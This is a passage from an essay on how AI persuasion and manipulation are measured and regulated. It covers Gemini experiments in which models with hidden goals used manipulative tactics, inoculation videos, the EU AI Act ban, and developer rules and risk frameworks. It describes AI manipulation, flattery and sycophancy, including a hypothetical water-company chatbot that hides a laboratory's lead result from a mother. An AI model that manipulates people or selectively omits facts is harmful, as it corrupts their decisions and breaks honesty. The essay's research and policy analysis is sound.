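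The presence of a persuasive technique also doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind. In a study of a voice chatbot, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that more sycophantic conversations were not associated with more change of opinion, though participants rated them as more persuasive. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which replies succeed on a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions and mark the replies that change their minds. Given one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post, language models picked the successful one 57% to 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A system that combined the models' ratings of each reply with findings from psychology experiments reached 83%. But it predicted only which reply had worked, not whether it had worked by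 giving a good reason.

*Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) argues that propaganda labels need explanations, because readers tend to see propaganda they agree with as neutral or factual. It cites a user study in which GPT-4's explanations encouraged critical thinking and increased trust in automated systems. That increased trust has risks as well as benefits, since Theta's explanations also made people agree more with its wrong answers.

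### Developers' tests with people

Developers who want to know whether their own model manipulates people face the same two problems. They can count techniques in its replies or measure whether people change their minds, but neither quite measures manipulation.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements. A third of the participants discussed a topic with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and that had been told not to deceive anyone. The rest read cards slanted towards one side.

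The researchers measured beliefs before and after. They also asked people to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment for a cause. (The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.)

In the policy conversations, another language model searched Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% without those instructions. The 8.8% is more worrying for a developer, because a customer could give a chatbot a sales target without mentioning manipulation.

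Yet using more tactics did not reliably increase Gemini's influence. On public policy, both versions of Gemini persuaded people more than the cards did on most measures, with no significant difference between the two. In the other subjects, the manipulative instructions did increase Gemini's influence on some outcomes. For example, they made people more likely to switch to the supplement it favoured.

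People were less likely to shift toward the position Gemini argued for when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged some group. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. Appeals to fear may have put people off, but Gemini may also have used them more when people were already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of influence "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because it can't distinguish people Gemini manipulated from people persuaded by a good argument. To distinguish them, researchers could tell participants after the conversation which claims were false or exaggerated, then ask for their opinions again.

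The experiments give developers a reason not to rely on simulations. Gemini used manipulative tactics more often when the researchers replaced human participants with simulated ones. Results also differed by topic and country, especially between India and the other two countries, so a reassuring result for politics in Britain is weak evidence about investment advice in India.

### Berkeley's remedy

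A reader can't wait for a developer's test results before deciding about a leaflet. Berkeley gives some advice that fits her situation, just after his remark about Aristotle. Because words so easily mislead us, he says, he will try to consider his ideas "bare and naked" and keep their names out of his thoughts. He expects this to free him from purely verbal disputes and make it hard to go wrong. He asks readers to do the same with his own book and use it as an occasion for their own thinking.

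A reader of the alarm leaflet could follow this advice by asking what "toxic filth" refers to. If she finds a particular chemical, a dose and an effect on the body, she can start to judge the claim. If she finds nothing specific, she has learned that the phrase provoked a feeling in her without giving any grounds for it.

Berkeley was not confident that he could manage this himself. The advantages depend on "an entire deliverance from the deception of words", he writes, "which I dare hardly promise myself", because we start connecting words with ideas so early and long habit strengthens the connection. He thought it would be easier for people who know that words do not always stand for ideas.

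If he was right about the passions, the feeling a word raises may persist even after a reader finds no idea behind it. The advice also suits people who can judge the matter for themselves. Most readers have no useful idea of what 40 micrograms of lead per litre would do to a child, but that figure may be the best reason in the leaflet. They need to ask who measured it and who says it is dangerous, which are questions about people more than about ideas.

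### Ninety-second lessons

Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tried to teach a similar habit to large numbers of people in *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022). They made five animated videos, each about 90 seconds long. Each warned viewers about one manipulative technique and showed harmless examples of it. One video covered emotionally manipulative language. The researchers call this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened form of a disease.

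In six online experiments with about 6,500 people, participants watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then judged social media posts, some of which used the technique. One post linked baby formula to a "horrific" outbreak of a "terrifying" new disease among helpless infants, while its neutral counterpart mentioned an outbreak of a new disease. People who had seen the relevant video were better at recognising the technique and more confident about it. They also distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of post when rating trustworthiness. The videos had smaller effects on what people said they would share.

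The researchers also ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and asked a single test question within a day. Among 22,632 users, those who had seen an advertisement recognised the technique about five percentage points more often than those who had not. The gain was small, but the viewers had not volunteered for a lesson, and the advertisements cost very little per viewer.

The practical value of this gain is less clear. The YouTube question tested recognition, not whether people believed or shared fewer falsehoods. In the baby formula example, both posts make the same claim about a disease. A viewer who distrusts only the frightening post has noticed its wording but is no better able to judge whether the formula is safe. If the formula is contaminated, her new suspicion of the post could do harm.

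Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham found a related problem in 2023 when they reanalysed experiments on games that teach people to spot misinformation. Players became more likely to call any news item false, but no better at telling true items from false ones. Roozenbeek's videos may not have this effect, because participants had to distinguish manipulative posts from neutral ones. But the video experiments treated the emotional version of a post as the manipulative one, so they could not show whether viewers would still trust an emotional message that was accurate, such as a frightened doctor's correct warning.

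Recognising a tactic may not undo its influence either. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted its conversation to readings from participants' bodies, and the researchers revealed this halfway through the session. Afterwards, participants evaluated the chatbot differently, but their attitudes shifted much as they had before. The revelation always came at the midpoint, so the order of the conversations may explain the change in evaluations. Still, the result resembles those of the experiments with AI labels, in which learning the source also made little difference to persuasion.

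### Putting it in neutral words

Someone who doubts her own reaction could ask a language model to rewrite the leaflet in neutral words, then read both versions as a small matched-wording comparison. If she wanted to vote no after reading "dump toxic filth" but has no objection to "add a fluoride compound", her objection probably came mostly from the wording.

The method fails badly if she reads only the neutral version. A model might turn the true alarm "There is poison in your taps and your children are drinking it" into "Testing has identified lead in some household water." The rewrite is accurate, but it leaves out that the amount is dangerous, which "poison" implied, and it makes an emergency sound routine. Going by Tannenbaum's review of fear appeals, a town that softened every warning would probably persuade fewer people to stop drinking the water.

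The bottled-water seller, meanwhile, gains from the treatment. It would turn his message into the same calm sentence about lead, still false but without the language that might have made a careful reader suspicious.

A better rewrite would keep the emotion and supply the grounds for it: "The laboratory found lead at four times the legal limit. Lead can permanently harm children's brains. Use bottled water until the council replaces the pipes." This version is still frightening because the facts are frightening, and it also offers a remedy and names a source that someone can check. The seller could not honestly write this, because he has no laboratory result.

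### The European prohibition

Rules raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a rule against frightening language could block true warnings while allowing calmly worded deception. Suppose a laboratory has found dangerous levels of lead in a town's water, and a mother asks two chatbots whether she can use the water to mix baby formula.

A health charity's chatbot warns her, "No. Your water contains enough lead to harm your baby's brain for life. Don't use another drop." The water company's chatbot reassures her, "We monitor the water regularly, and no case of lead poisoning has been confirmed in the town." Both statements are true, but no doctor has tested anyone there for lead poisoning. The company has told its chatbot not to mention the laboratory's result, to avoid complaints.

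Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. A system is banned only if it meets all of the article's conditions.

| Condition | The warning | The reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, techniques | No, it is open and accurate | Probably, it misleads by leaving out the result |
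| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to decide on good information | No, it gives her the fact she needs | Yes, it keeps that fact from her |
| She therefore makes a decision she would not otherwise have made | She changes her mind, but because of the information | Yes, she uses the tap |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | No | Yes, to the baby |

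The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published the same month, support this reading. They count presenting misleading information, as well as false information, as a deceptive technique. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason if, like the warning, it is transparent, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves.

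"Purposefully" is an odd word to apply to software. The guidelines partly address this by allowing for the possibility that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without being designed to use them. This, together with the Act's words "objective, or the effect", makes it harder for a company to excuse a model that learned to flatter or pressure people because users rewarded it.

The condition about harm excludes much more. If the company's chatbot used the same trick to sell an overpriced water filter, the mother would lose some money, and regulators would struggle to call that significant harm unless it affected many people or those who could least afford it. A companion app that delays a single goodbye would probably fall outside the ban too. In one of the guidelines' examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking, and the Commission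 does not consider significant harm likely. The Act therefore does not forbid bypassing people's reasons as such.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome, whereas they also count attempts that fail. A developer testing a model before release can observe attempts much more easily than later harm. A regulator has to prove more, including that people decided differently because of the technique. Nobody can observe how one person would have decided without it, but many companies test different wordings on randomly chosen customers, and those records could show a technique's average effect.

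It is less clear how the prohibition applies when a person uses a language model to draft a misleading leaflet and then distributes it herself, because her readers never interact with an AI system.

### The developers' own rules

Some developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Among these, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closest to the distinction between warranted and unwarranted feeling. It says that Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's "rational agency", and that it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a rough test, it adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

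The warning passes because the fear is accurate and bears directly on what the mother should do. The reassurance fails because the constitution's honesty rules forbid Claude from deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It would also fail the disclosure test, because no chatbot could comfortably tell the mother that it had left out the laboratory's result so that she wouldn't complain.

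The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and it lists psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering. Under its rules, withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding is also a form of lying. The reassurance breaks these rules for much the same reason that it breaks Anthropic's. The warning is acceptable because it conceals nothing. The Model Spec puts less weight than Anthropic's text on whether an emotion fits the facts, so a sincere but overly emotional message would be easier to fault under Anthropic's.

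Both documents treat persuasion differently when a user asks for it. Anthropic's honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts, so a one-sided essay written at a user's request is not a lie, though Claude should still consider the harm it might do. The Model Spec allows general political persuasion but not content that exploits the characteristics of particular people or groups for political manipulation. The resident could probably get help with an alarming leaflet for the whole town, but she should not get help with one designed to play on the anxieties of first-time mothers.

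These documents state what the companies want, and training does not always achieve it, as OpenAI found with its flattering update to GPT-4o.

### Thresholds for dangerous persuasion

Developers also publish risk frameworks, which apply to whole models rather than single messages and set out which abilities would require extra precautions. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to result in severe harm. Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro with an early version of the tests that Akbulut and colleagues describe, and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

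OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework's list of tracked risks in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of the four risks on the original 2023 list. The company said it would instead handle the problem through the Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

This approach has some merit, because the measured effects of AI persuasion fade so much that persuasion may not belong beside biological weapons. But rules about a model's behaviour don't commit a company to measuring how persuasive the model has become. Google DeepMind's framework gives the company a reason to measure this, but the words "severe" and "substantially" leave it a lot of room in how it interprets the results.

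Neither chatbot's message would come near such a threshold. The water company's chatbot could well cause severe harm if it reassured a million households, yet it would need no unusual skill at persuasion to do so. Counting manipulative tactics, as Google DeepMind does, might give the reassurance a lower score than the warning, because the warning appeals to fear. Kmainasi and colleagues caution that people could use technique detectors to suppress legitimate criticism and satire, and recommend them only as an aid to trained human reviewers. In this case the reviewer would also need to see the laboratory's report.
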